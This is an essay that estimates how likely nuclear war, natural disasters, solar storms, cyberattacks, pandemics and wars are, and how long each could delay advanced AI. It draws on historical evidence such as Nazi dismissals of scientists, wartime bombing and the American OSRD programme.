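Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for events that have not happened in n years, estimates the chance of one in the next year as 1/(n + 2). After 81 years, the chance of any use of nuclear weapons in war, even a single one, is about 1.2% by this rule.

Near misses suggest that the long peace was partly luck. Bunn notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three. Averaged over 81 years, that crisis alone adds about 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk. In 2022, American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In 2025, India and Pakistan fought the first large air, missile and drone battles between nuclear-armed states.

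Estimates of the chance of a large nuclear war differ widely. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of emergency food, cites two quantitative models that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% per year. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, the median was 1%.

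| Estimate | Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, more than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Nuclear experts, more than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Two quantitative models, full-scale war | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Laplace's rule, any use in war | 1.2% | 11% | 45% |

The figures for longer periods assume that the yearly risk stays constant. We cannot rule out the 1% estimate from history, because at that rate there would still be a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without a full-scale war. But 1% is almost as high as the estimate for any use of nuclear weapons, and a war that began with one or two weapons might well stop there. So a yearly chance of 0.1% to 0.5% seems more reasonable for a full exchange, though a serious crisis between nuclear powers could raise it far above that within days.

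## Could a natural disaster, a pandemic or a long power failure halt it?

Most natural disasters would delay advanced AI by weeks or months at most. Earthquakes and storms have hit several places that the chip industry depends on, and production has recovered quickly. Setting advanced AI back by generations would probably require a pandemic that killed a large share of the world's workers, or an eruption or asteroid impact big enough to ruin harvests worldwide. A solar storm that destroyed hundreds of large power transformers could delay AI by several years, but experts disagree about whether any storm would do that much damage.

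### Earthquakes and storms

Taiwan has about 2,200 earthquakes a year, over 200 strong enough to feel, according to Fortune (2024). On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near its east coast. Chen and Lin, of the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia, reported that TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within 10 hours, and more than 80% at its newer fabs. All its fabs were back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). TSMC lost about $92 million after insurance, roughly 0.5% of one quarter's revenue.

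TSMC was partly lucky, because the power stayed on, the buildings stood, the EUV machines escaped damage, and its Taiwanese fabs are on the west coast, away from the epicentre. Several earthquakes followed in January 2025. The strongest was weaker but closer to the fabs in Tainan, and TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* gives a larger loss for that month, NT$5.3 billion compared with NT$3 billion. In 1999 an earthquake that killed about 2,400 people stopped fabs in Hsinchu for about a week, mainly because the power failed.

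An earthquake directly under a group of fabs could do much more harm, but TSMC's leading fabs are in several cities, so a single earthquake is unlikely to wreck them all. Suppose an earthquake cut the world's AI chip production by 30% for two years. The stock of AI chips, which tripled in 2025, would grow about 2.4-fold per year. Compute would end up about five months behind its old path, and advanced AI would arrive two to five months late, depending on how much of AI's progress comes from compute.

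Later in 2024, a storm hit a different weak point, the supply of high-purity quartz. Chipmakers' suppliers melt silicon in crucibles made from this quartz, and two companies at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine most of the world's supply. Hunterbrook's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE* puts the two mines' share at over 80%, though Hunterbrook's affiliated fund held related shares and so had an interest in the story. Both companies stopped work on 26 September as Hurricane Helene approached, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024). Floods then destroyed roads and homes in the area. On 1 October, the Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024) reported that no reopening date was in sight.

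Sibelco was producing again by 10 October, two weeks after it stopped, according to WFDD's *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* (2024). The mine had only minor damage. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reported that Sibelco's finished stock was safe and that restoring power was crucial. Sibelco restarted shipments at once, then gradually raised production to full capacity.

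These recoveries are good evidence that the chip industry can cope with a short stoppage, even at a site with few substitutes. They are weaker evidence about a disaster that destroys specialised equipment, since neither event did. Both recoveries also needed electricity, so a longer power failure would have delayed them.

### How does a solar storm damage a power grid?

A solar storm, or geomagnetic storm, is a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field caused by an eruption on the Sun. It can damage a grid in five steps:

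1. The Sun throws out a coronal mass ejection, a huge cloud of charged particles with its own magnetic field. The cloud takes between 14 and 96 hours to reach Earth. If its field points north when it arrives, little happens, but if it points south, it can set off a severe storm.
2. The rapid changes in Earth's magnetic field create an electric field in the ground. This field is stronger over rock that conducts electricity poorly, such as that of the Appalachian Mountains.
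3. The electric field drives a current along power lines. The current enters and leaves the grid through the wires that connect large transformers to the ground.
4. Normal grid current reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second, but the storm's current changes so slowly that it acts like direct current. It magnetises a transformer's iron core in one direction and overloads the core during half of each cycle.
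5. Magnetic fields leak out of the core and heat the windings and other metal parts. The transformer also distorts the grid's current and makes it harder for operators to keep the voltage steady.

Long lines are vulnerable because the voltage adds up along them. If a line of length L lies along an even electric field E, and its circuit has resistance R, the current is:

I = E · L / R

An electric field of 5 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line produces 1,000 volts. If the resistance is 4 ohms, 250 amperes would flow, or about 83 in each of the line's three phases. American grid rules have required a transformer to be checked for overheating at 75 amperes per phase. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a storm expected once in 250 years could produce fields of up to 32 volts per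 kilometre in parts of the United States, and about 1,100 volts along the worst-affected lines.

The best-known extreme solar storm, the Carrington event of September 1859, disrupted telegraphs worldwide, and some operators saw their equipment spark, but there were no power grids to damage. In March 1989 a weaker storm collapsed the grid in Quebec in about ninety seconds and left over six million people without power for about nine hours. Repairs to the grid cost only about $13 million. The same storm is blamed for the failure of a large transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey.

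An 1859-class storm could be much worse than the one in 1989. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) notes that extreme storms could produce electric fields more than twice as strong. The worst effects could also move towards the equator, to places such as the southern United States and southern Europe, where grids rarely face strong storms.

### How likely is another 1859-class storm?

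Estimates of the chance of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 range from under 1% to about 12% per decade. According to *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025), storms in 1872 and 1921 were about that strong. Three such storms in 167 years would suggest a chance of about 16% per decade. But starting the count with a famous storm exaggerates the rate, and excluding the 1859 storm lowers the figure to about 11%. With so few storms, the record is consistent with a wide range of rates.

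Researchers therefore use the many smaller storms to estimate how often the largest ones occur, and the answer depends heavily on the curve they fit. As storm strength increases, the chance of a storm falls slowly under a power law but eventually much faster under a lognormal curve. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, estimated the chance of an extreme storm at 10.3% per decade with the power law and 3.0% with the lognormal.

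An earlier estimate by Riley, 12% per decade, became the most popular. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, criticised it as unrepresentative because it assumed a power law. But a lognormal curve does not always give a low estimate. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* uses one and finds about 1.13 such storms per century. *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) cites two estimates in between. The lowest is from *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña et al., 2019), which modelled the time between storms.

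| Estimate | Chance per decade | Implied chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Riley's 2012 estimate, cited by Open Philanthropy | 12% | 72% |
| *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* | 11% | 68% |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% | 66% |
| Kataoka, cited in *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* | 4% to 6% | 34% to 46% |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% | 26% |
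| Yermolaev and colleagues, cited in *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* | 2% | 18% |
| Moriña et al. | 0.5% to 1.9% | 5% to 17% |

The margins of error are also wide. Riley and Love's power law, for example, allows anything from 0.9% to 18.7% per decade. The storm is likely enough to consider in an AI forecast, so its effect depends mostly on how long the power would stay off.

### Would the blackout last days or years?

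A 2008 workshop report from the National Academies cited a study by the Metatech Corporation, which found that a geomagnetic storm like the one in 1921 would cut power to more than 130 million Americans and put over 350 large transformers at risk of permanent damage. Another estimate in the report put the cost of a severe storm at $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, with recovery taking 4 to 10 years.

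The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the grid, disagreed. Its *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* describes a voltage collapse as much more likely than the loss of many transformers. In a voltage collapse, protective equipment disconnects parts of the grid and the power goes off, but most of the hardware survives, so operators can restore power within hours or days. NERC accepted that some older transformers could fail.

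Waggel, an official at the American energy regulator, concluded in *Addressing Space Weather Impacts on the US Electric Grid* that there was too little information to say whether collapse, transformer damage or both would be the most likely result.

Newer modelling falls between the two forecasts. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that overheated transformers would cut off about 5.1 million Americans in a 250-year storm, at a cost of $1.81 billion a day. That is about 1.5% of the population, compared with over 40% in the Metatech study. The model leaves out voltage collapse and failures that spread across the grid, so the initial blackout could be much larger. The most likely result therefore seems to be a wide blackout lasting days, combined with local damage lasting months. The storm of May 2024,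 the strongest in two decades, caused no major blackout, but it was much weaker than the 1859 storm.

Operators can also use the hours of warning to protect the grid. Verma and colleagues tested three ways of temporarily disconnecting parts of Virginia's grid and found that one was worth its cost in all twelve storms they modelled. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, yet even a storm expected once in 250 years put only about 535,000 of the state's people at risk of losing power.

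The uncertainty matters because large transformers have become harder to replace. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported waits of 5 to 16 months. By mid-2025 the average wait was about two and a half years for power transformers and nearly three years for those that connect generators to the grid, according to EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. The department's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* gives three to four years for large units, and ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) also reports waits of up to four years. Data centre companies also compete for these transformers.

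Factories can't quickly make more transformers. pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) explains that engineers often have to design each one for its site, and that the core needs a special kind of steel. Getting the machinery for a new factory can alone take two to four years. In an emergency, governments could move existing orders to the front of the queue, and utilities could use spares. A few dozen failures would probably be manageable. But if 350 failed, that would be more than a sixth of the roughly 2,000 extra-high-voltage transformers in the United States, and replacing them could take many years.

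The effect on AI would be small in the milder case. If American data centres lost power in the same proportion as people do in the newer model, about 1% of the world's AI compute would stop, which is less than a week's normal growth. In the Metatech case the loss would be about 30%, or around three months' growth. The larger problem would be the economic crisis in the country that leads AI development. But companies could send new chips to data centres abroad, and Taiwan's fabs are at a latitude where solar storms are usually weaker. One to five years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay from a blackout on that scale.

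### How is a nuclear pulse different?

The electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere or in space can affect a huge area without harming people directly. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* describes its three parts:

- **E1** rises within nanoseconds and can reach 50,000 volts per metre. It can damage electronics, including the devices that protect and control the grid.
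- **E2** resembles lightning and lasts up to 10 milliseconds. It is too weak to do much harm to transmission lines.
- **E3** lasts from a second to a few minutes. It drives slow currents through lines and transformers, as a solar storm does.

A solar storm has no equivalent of E1, but it can last for days, which gives transformers more time to overheat. A nuclear explosion 200 kilometres up could expose about 3 million square miles to E1, though most of that area would get less than the maximum. In 1962 an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime knocked out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away.

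The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies support, published a three-year study of the effects in 2019. It found that a pulse could black out a region but not the whole United States, and would do little damage to large transformers. If utilities had first protected their equipment against E1, recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts.

That condition matters because many utilities had not met it. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) argued that relying on EPRI's methods and conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI's own researchers also warned against reading too much into the result. They had studied only the transmission system, but a pulse "would hit everything", one of them said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts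 and How to Protect Against Them*.

Unlike a power cut, E1 might destroy some of the chips in data centres, or the cooling and power equipment they need. It is hard to estimate how many would survive, because that depends on each building's wiring and shielding. Only a country with nuclear weapons could cause such a pulse, and an attack on the United States would probably lead to a nuclear war. The pulse is therefore best seen as lengthening the delay that a nuclear war would cause.

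### Could a cyberattack do the same damage?

Attacks on infrastructure increased in late 2026. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) reports AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current official term for artificial intelligence.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

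Governments also prepare attacks over long periods. In August the United States disrupted a Chinese-backed operation that had for years targeted organisations in important sectors, including power companies and the Department of Energy (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Geller reported in June that the acting head of CISA had called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable (2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). American policy has moved from trying to prevent every attack towards recovering quickly.

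None of these warnings describes a long blackout. The FBI's notice is mainly about breaking into systems and stealing data, which is much easier than keeping a power grid down. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. Physical damage to transformers would take longer to repair, but attackers would have to succeed at many sites with different equipment.

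Unlike storms, hackers can deliberately strike again after a repair, and a government could time its cyberattacks to coincide with a war. A country fighting over Taiwan, for example, might also try to shut down the power to its rival's data centres. Even then, repeated cyberattacks would probably add months to the delay from the war. On their own, they would more likely delay AI companies by days or weeks.

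### Very large eruptions and asteroid impacts

Volcanoes cool the climate mainly through sulphur. A powerful eruption lifts sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Most of the droplets fall out within two or three years.

Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in 1815 and cooled the world by roughly half a degree Celsius. Frost and rain ruined harvests in parts of Europe and North America the next year, and food prices rose sharply. Eruptions of this size happen once or twice in a thousand years, so the chance of one in any century is about 10% to 20%.

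A Tambora-sized eruption today would probably reduce harvests by less than the roughly 7% that Xia and colleagues estimated for the smallest nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The bigger danger would be governments' response. Several countries restricted food exports when prices rose in 2007 and 2008, and similar bans could leave Taiwan and South Korea short of food. Ash could also interrupt air freight, which carries most AI chips, though probably only for weeks. Such an eruption might delay advanced AI by a few months, or by a year or two if it set off a financial crisis or a collapse in trade.

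A supereruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, several times as much as Tambora. The geological record suggests that one happens about every 17,000 years, a chance of about 0.6% per century, but the true rate could be about three times higher or lower. Toba, also in Indonesia, was the largest of the past 100,000 years. Estimates of the cooling it caused range from about 1°C to more than 10°C. The mildest cooling in that range would cause a few bad harvests, but because the world stores only a few months' supply of grain, the most severe could cause a famine that breaks up states and sets AI development back by generations.

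Asteroids are a smaller risk. One at least a kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years and could throw up enough dust to damage harvests worldwide. That rate implies a chance of about 0.02% per century, but astronomers have found about 95% of the large asteroids near Earth. None of these is on course to hit in the next hundred years, which lowers the chance for that period to around 0.001%.

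Smaller asteroids hit more often, and astronomers have found a smaller share of them. One about 140 metres across hits roughly every 20,000 years and could devastate a region. But Taiwan, the chip industry's weakest point, covers less than 0.01% of Earth's surface, so the chance of an asteroid hitting it is tiny.

### What did COVID-19 do to AI, and what would a worse pandemic do?

COVID-19 caused a chip shortage, but chip production did not collapse. People working from home bought more computers, while carmakers cancelled orders and then found that chipmakers had given their capacity to other customers. World chip sales rose by about 7% in 2020 and 26% in 2021, and TSMC's revenue grew by about a quarter in 2020. The shortage lasted into 2022, mainly because demand had grown faster than fabs could expand, and it kept carmakers from building millions of vehicles.

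Scientists lost some working time during the COVID-19 pandemic. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020), in *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, surveyed about 4,500 senior researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020 and found that their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Scientists who needed laboratories and those with young children lost the most research time. Computer scientists were among those who lost the least, probably because they could do most of their work from home.

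AI progress continued during the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in mid-2020, and that November DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody knows how much further the field would have got without the pandemic, but any delay was too small to be obvious.

COVID-19 was a mild test, however, because it killed only roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the world's people, most of them past working age. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 1% to 5%, including many young adults. It is probably the only pandemic of the past three centuries to kill more than 1% of humanity within a few years. On that record alone, the chance of another is about 30% per century. Medicine has improved since then, but people also travel much more.

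A deadlier disease would affect fabs and grids mainly by keeping people away from work. Many jobs there need someone on site with years of training. Suppose a fab has 200 essential jobs and five people who can do each, and that each person is absent with probability p. The chance that at least one job has nobody to do it is:

1 − (1 − p⁵)²⁰⁰

The chance is about 0.2% when 10% of staff are absent and about 87% when 40% are. A fab that copes easily with a COVID-like wave could therefore stop in a worse one, even if most of its staff were healthy and willing to work. These numbers are illustrative, and real companies could retrain people or run fewer machines. But infections spread within teams, so the people who can do the same job might all fall ill at once.

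Grid operators face the same problem with smaller teams. In spring 2020 New York's grid operator housed 37 of its staff at its control centres to keep them from catching the virus. This would work for a few months, but operators also need repair crews, fuel deliveries and spare parts. If those failed, the power would go off, and data centres and fabs would stop too.

A pandemic on the scale of 1918 might close fabs for weeks at a time and delay advanced AI by a few months to two years. If a disease killed a third of the world's people, companies would have to train replacements for staff at every stage of the supply chain, while governments struggled to keep food, water and power going. The buildings, machines, written knowledge and most experts would survive. Recovery could take five to twenty years if states held together, and generations if they did not.

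Few natural diseases have been as deadly as the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the 14th century, before there were antibiotics to treat it. An engineered disease could be worse, because someone might design it to spread easily and kill often, or release it in many cities at once. We have no historical record from which to estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic. A range of 1% to 10% per century for a pandemic, natural or engineered, that kills a third of humanity is therefore little more than a guess.

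### How do the hazards compare?

The table gives the chance of each disaster over a century. If advanced AI is ten years away, the chance that a rare disaster comes first is about a tenth of the figure shown. The delays are rough judgements, as are the chances of a direct earthquake hit, lasting transformer damage and the deadliest pandemics.

| Hazard | Chance per century | Input it removes | Likely delay to advanced AI |
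|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake that stops Taiwan's fabs for days | Nearly certain | Wafer production | Days at most |
| Earthquake that wrecks a group of leading fabs | 5% to 20% | Wafer production and packaging | 2 months to 1 year |
| Storm or flood at a key mine or factory | Nearly certain | One material or part | None to a few weeks |
| 1859-class solar storm, with a brief blackout | 5% to 70% | Electricity for hours or days | Days or weeks |
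| Solar storm that destroys hundreds of transformers | 1% to 10% | Electricity for months or years | 1 to 5 years |
| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Lower than the chance of nuclear war | Electricity and some electronics | Months to years, in addition to the effects of the war |
| Major cyberattack on a power grid | Nearly certain | Electricity for hours or days | None to a few weeks, or months if repeated |
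| Tambora-sized eruption | 10% to 20% | Some food, trade and air freight | A few months to 2 years |
| Supereruption | About 0.6% | Food, trade and perhaps working states | Several years to generations |
| Asteroid of 1 kilometre or more | About 0.001% | Food, trade and perhaps working states | Several years to generations |
| Pandemic on the scale of 1918 | About 30% | Staff, for weeks or months at a time | A few months to 2 years |
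| Pandemic that kills a third of humanity | 1% to 10% | Staff at every stage, then power and trade | 5 years to generations |

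## Does war slow research or speed it up?

War has usually slowed research in countries where scientists fled, died or lost contact with colleagues abroad. It has also sped up a few technologies in countries that stayed intact and spent heavily on them. A war that spared the chip factories might bring advanced AI forward by several months. If the war destroyed the factories, government money would probably make up for only a small part of the delay.

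### Is it worse to lose scientists or laboratories?

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government ordered universities to dismiss Jewish staff and political opponents, and more than 1,000 academics lost their posts. Germany extended the law to Austria in 1938. By 1940 the two countries had dismissed 15% of their physicists and almost 19% of their mathematicians. Between 1942 and 1945, Allied bombing wrecked many university buildings.

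In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) could separate the effect of losing scientists from the effect of bomb damage because neither loss was spread evenly. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists. The bombs fell more or less at random. Only about 20% of British bombs got within five miles of their destination, according to a Progress Forum essay about the study with the same title.

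Waldinger measured the output of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. In simplified form, the model is:

output = D + Y + βₜ·S + γₜ·B

D is the department's usual output, and Y covers anything that affected all departments that year. S is the share of staff dismissed, and B is the share of buildings destroyed. βₜ and γₜ measure how strongly each loss still affected output in year t.

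Losing 10% of staff cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and the effect was still there in 1980. The effect of losing 10% of facilities was smaller, at 0.05 standard deviations, and had gone by 1961. In a 2012 draft of the study, Waldinger estimated that the dismissals led the affected departments to publish 9,576 fewer papers in top journals by 1980, about nine times the loss from the bombing. The dismissed scientists published only 1,181 such papers. Most of the loss came later, because departments that had lost their best scientists struggled to hire good replacements. Losing one of the top 5% of scientists reduced a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations.

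The world lost less than Germany did, because most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and the majority found university posts abroad. Some German departments may have gained recruits who would otherwise have gone to the damaged ones, in which case a comparison between departments exaggerates the national loss. The recovery from bombing was slow by the standards of AI forecasts. Waldinger has no data between 1950 and 1961, so it could have taken anywhere from about five to sixteen years.

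Newer evidence suggests that some equipment is much harder to replace. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and similar accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched each of 244 affected laboratory heads with a similar scientist elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average than their matches and showed no sign of catching up 20 years later.

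The lasting damage came from losing specialised equipment and materials that scientists had made themselves. In 2002 a fire in Santa Cruz, California, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only things they could buy again recovered within about two years. Baruffaldi and Gaessler think this fits Waldinger's result, since much of what the bombs destroyed was probably replaceable. A department can also recover by hiring new people, even if the scientists who lost their equipment never recover.

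### What happened when science split into two camps?

The First World War did little direct damage to universities in Britain, Germany or the United States, but it cut their scientists off from one another. Journals arrived late, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger measured the effect in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), using papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

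Scientists' citations of recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from their own country, but their citations of pre-war enemy work did not fall in the same way. This suggests that scientists mostly did not know about the new research, since a scientist who refused to cite Germans on principle would presumably have stopped citing the older papers too.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields by how much they had depended on research from the enemy camp. American biochemists had relied heavily on its leading research, while American biologists had relied more on American work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3%. The drop in papers was also far larger among the most productive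 scientists.

The war's other disruptions to science probably do not explain the result. Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same years, allowed for differences between countries and fields, and used obituaries to check that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at a higher rate. The effect also remained when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas.

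### Ukraine since 2022 and the Soviet Union after 1991

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 caused similar losses in Ukraine. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021, although many of the 2022 papers reported work done before the invasion. The war had damaged 22 of Ukraine's top 100 universities, but Ganguli and Waldinger thought this damage had so far had only a minor effect on output, and that the loss of people and of contacts abroad mattered more.

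Estimates of how many scientists left Ukraine vary widely. Ganguli and Waldinger looked for foreign addresses on the papers of 535 leading scientists and found them for 5.4%. De Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach surveyed 2,559 scientists in late 2022 for *The Effects of War on Ukrainian Research* (2023) and estimated that 18.5% had left. The survey's estimate is probably more accurate, because many emigrants kept their Ukrainian jobs and continued to publish under their old addresses. Only 14% of the emigrants had found long-term contracts abroad, according to Physics World.

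De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated that Ukraine had lost a fifth of its research capacity, counting both departures and reduced working time. That is about twice the cut in working hours that COVID-19 caused among American and European scientists in April 2020. They thought about 7% of scientists would have been lost for good if the war had ended at the time of their estimate.

The damage also depended on the field. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), which covers publications up to 2023, found that output fell in resource-intensive fields, particularly medical research, among both scientists who left and those who stayed. In the social sciences and humanities, the number of Ukrainian papers kept rising. *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists* (2024) reports that 16 of 22 leading authors in these fields published less in 2023 than in 2021. But they were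 chosen because they published a lot in 2021, so some would probably have published less in 2023 even without the war.

The Soviet Union's scientific system collapsed without a war. After 1991 its successor states were in economic crisis and had little money for research, and many scientists emigrated, as Ganguli explained in CEPR's *War and science* (2023). Others stayed but gave up science because they had low pay and no materials. The number of researchers in Russia fell by more than half during the 1990s. Emigration also harmed the careers of the doctoral students who stayed, because they had fewer experienced people to learn from.

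The financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of about $500 each to more than 28,000 former Soviet scientists. Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled the output of newly qualified scientists and kept more of them in research. A financial crash that hit AI companies might therefore do less lasting harm if governments quickly paid to keep research teams together.

### What did the American war effort speed up?

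The United States had almost the opposite experience in the Second World War. In June 1940, eighteen months before the country entered the war, President Roosevelt approved a committee to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. It grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which the engineer Vannevar Bush ran. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts OSRD's total spending at over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. That was ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously spent on research. By October 1941, OSRD projects involved 78% of the country's top physicists.

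The projects started from very different levels of knowledge, and their results differed just as much.

| Project | What scientists had at the start | Result by the end of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | The basic science and, from Britain, a powerful source of microwaves | Over 100 radar systems |
| Atomic bomb | The discovery of nuclear fission and the idea of a chain reaction | First controlled chain reaction in December 1942, first bomb in July 1945 |
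| Natural penicillin | A purified drug that nobody could make in quantity | From enough for about 40 patients a month in 1942 to about 650,000 in June 1945 |
| Synthetic penicillin | A drug whose molecular structure nobody knew | No workable process |
| New malaria drugs | Older drugs with unpleasant side effects | Chloroquine, too late for the war; soldiers took an older drug |

Computing advanced too. British engineers built electromechanical machines to break the German Enigma cipher, and from 1944 used Colossus, a programmable electronic machine, against another German cipher. The US Army paid for ENIAC, which the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* describes as the first general-purpose digital computer. The army wanted it to calculate artillery tables, but engineers finished it only after the war.

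War did not help computing everywhere. Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a programmable computer, in Berlin in 1941, but the German authorities refused to pay for an electronic successor, and bombing destroyed the Z3 in 1943. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so most later engineers could not learn from it directly. Electronic computers might have arrived without the war, but probably a few years later, because few peacetime customers would have paid for an untested machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes.

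### Did the gains last?

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat tracked American patents from 1930 to 1970. They grouped the patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and compared the clusters by how much of their wartime invention OSRD had funded. Before the war, the clusters were growing at similar rates. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, then fell back, and by 1960 were ten times their pre-war level.

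New companies moved into these places and hired people with the right skills, so growth continued without depending on further government money. The gains seem to have been concentrated in counties that already patented heavily in the same fields, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*. By 1970, American patenting in the funded technologies was over 50% higher than in Britain and France. War damage in those two countries probably explains part of that gap.

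The case that the research programme caused progress is stronger than the case that the war as a whole did. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) found that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in American factories fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, or almost a fifth in total. Factories had to switch suddenly to making tanks and aircraft, then switch back. Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that most of what workers learned applied only to products the country soon stopped making.

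Field measures something different from Gross and Sampat, so both accounts can be right. A government can speed up the development of radar while making the rest of industry less efficient. The effect of war on AI research would depend on whether AI was among the favoured technologies and whether the industries it depends on could keep working.

### Why did it work in the United States?

Britain had invented the key component of the new radar sets and had purified penicillin, but it had no spare industrial capacity. The Oxford team behind penicillin could not persuade British drug companies, which were struggling with the war, to produce enough even for human tests. Britain took both the radar component and penicillin to the United States, where laboratories and factories were out of reach of enemy bombers.

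Government money mattered more in 1940 than it might today because there had been so little of it before. OSRD could also review a project within a week, and contractors often started work weeks or months before signing a contract. When nobody knew which approach would succeed, OSRD tried several at once. For example, the atomic bomb project tried five ways of making the nuclear material and later abandoned at least two.

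Most of the successes also came from technologies that were close to use. OSRD's leaders chose projects that could help win the current war, and gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets for this reason. James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. For example, some scientists promised results on synthetic penicillin within months, but they faced unexpected scientific difficulties that money and urgency did not overcome. The atomic bomb is a partial exception, since much of the basic physics was still uncertain in 1940, but it took five years and an enormous industrial effort.

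### Which findings carry over to AI?

The finding about scientists probably applies fairly well to AI, because AI researchers are concentrated in a few cities. An attack on one of these cities could do more harm than the Nazi dismissals did to world science, since dead researchers cannot continue their work in another country. But AI companies might recover faster than German universities did, because they can attract recruits with very high pay and access to compute, and AI systems already do part of their research. A reader of the Progress Forum essay also wondered whether Germany struggled to recruit partly because its government had driven people out on purpose, which would not be true of a company that lost staff in a missile attack.

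The finding about buildings does not apply well to AI. Bombing caused about $300,000 of damage to Cologne's chemistry institute and a little over $800,000 to its institute of applied physics, in 2011 dollars, according to *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was more than 8,000 times the combined damage. A university could rebuild a 1940s laboratory with an ordinary budget and ordinary materials, but an AI company cannot replace its chips unless some of the world's most complicated factories are working.

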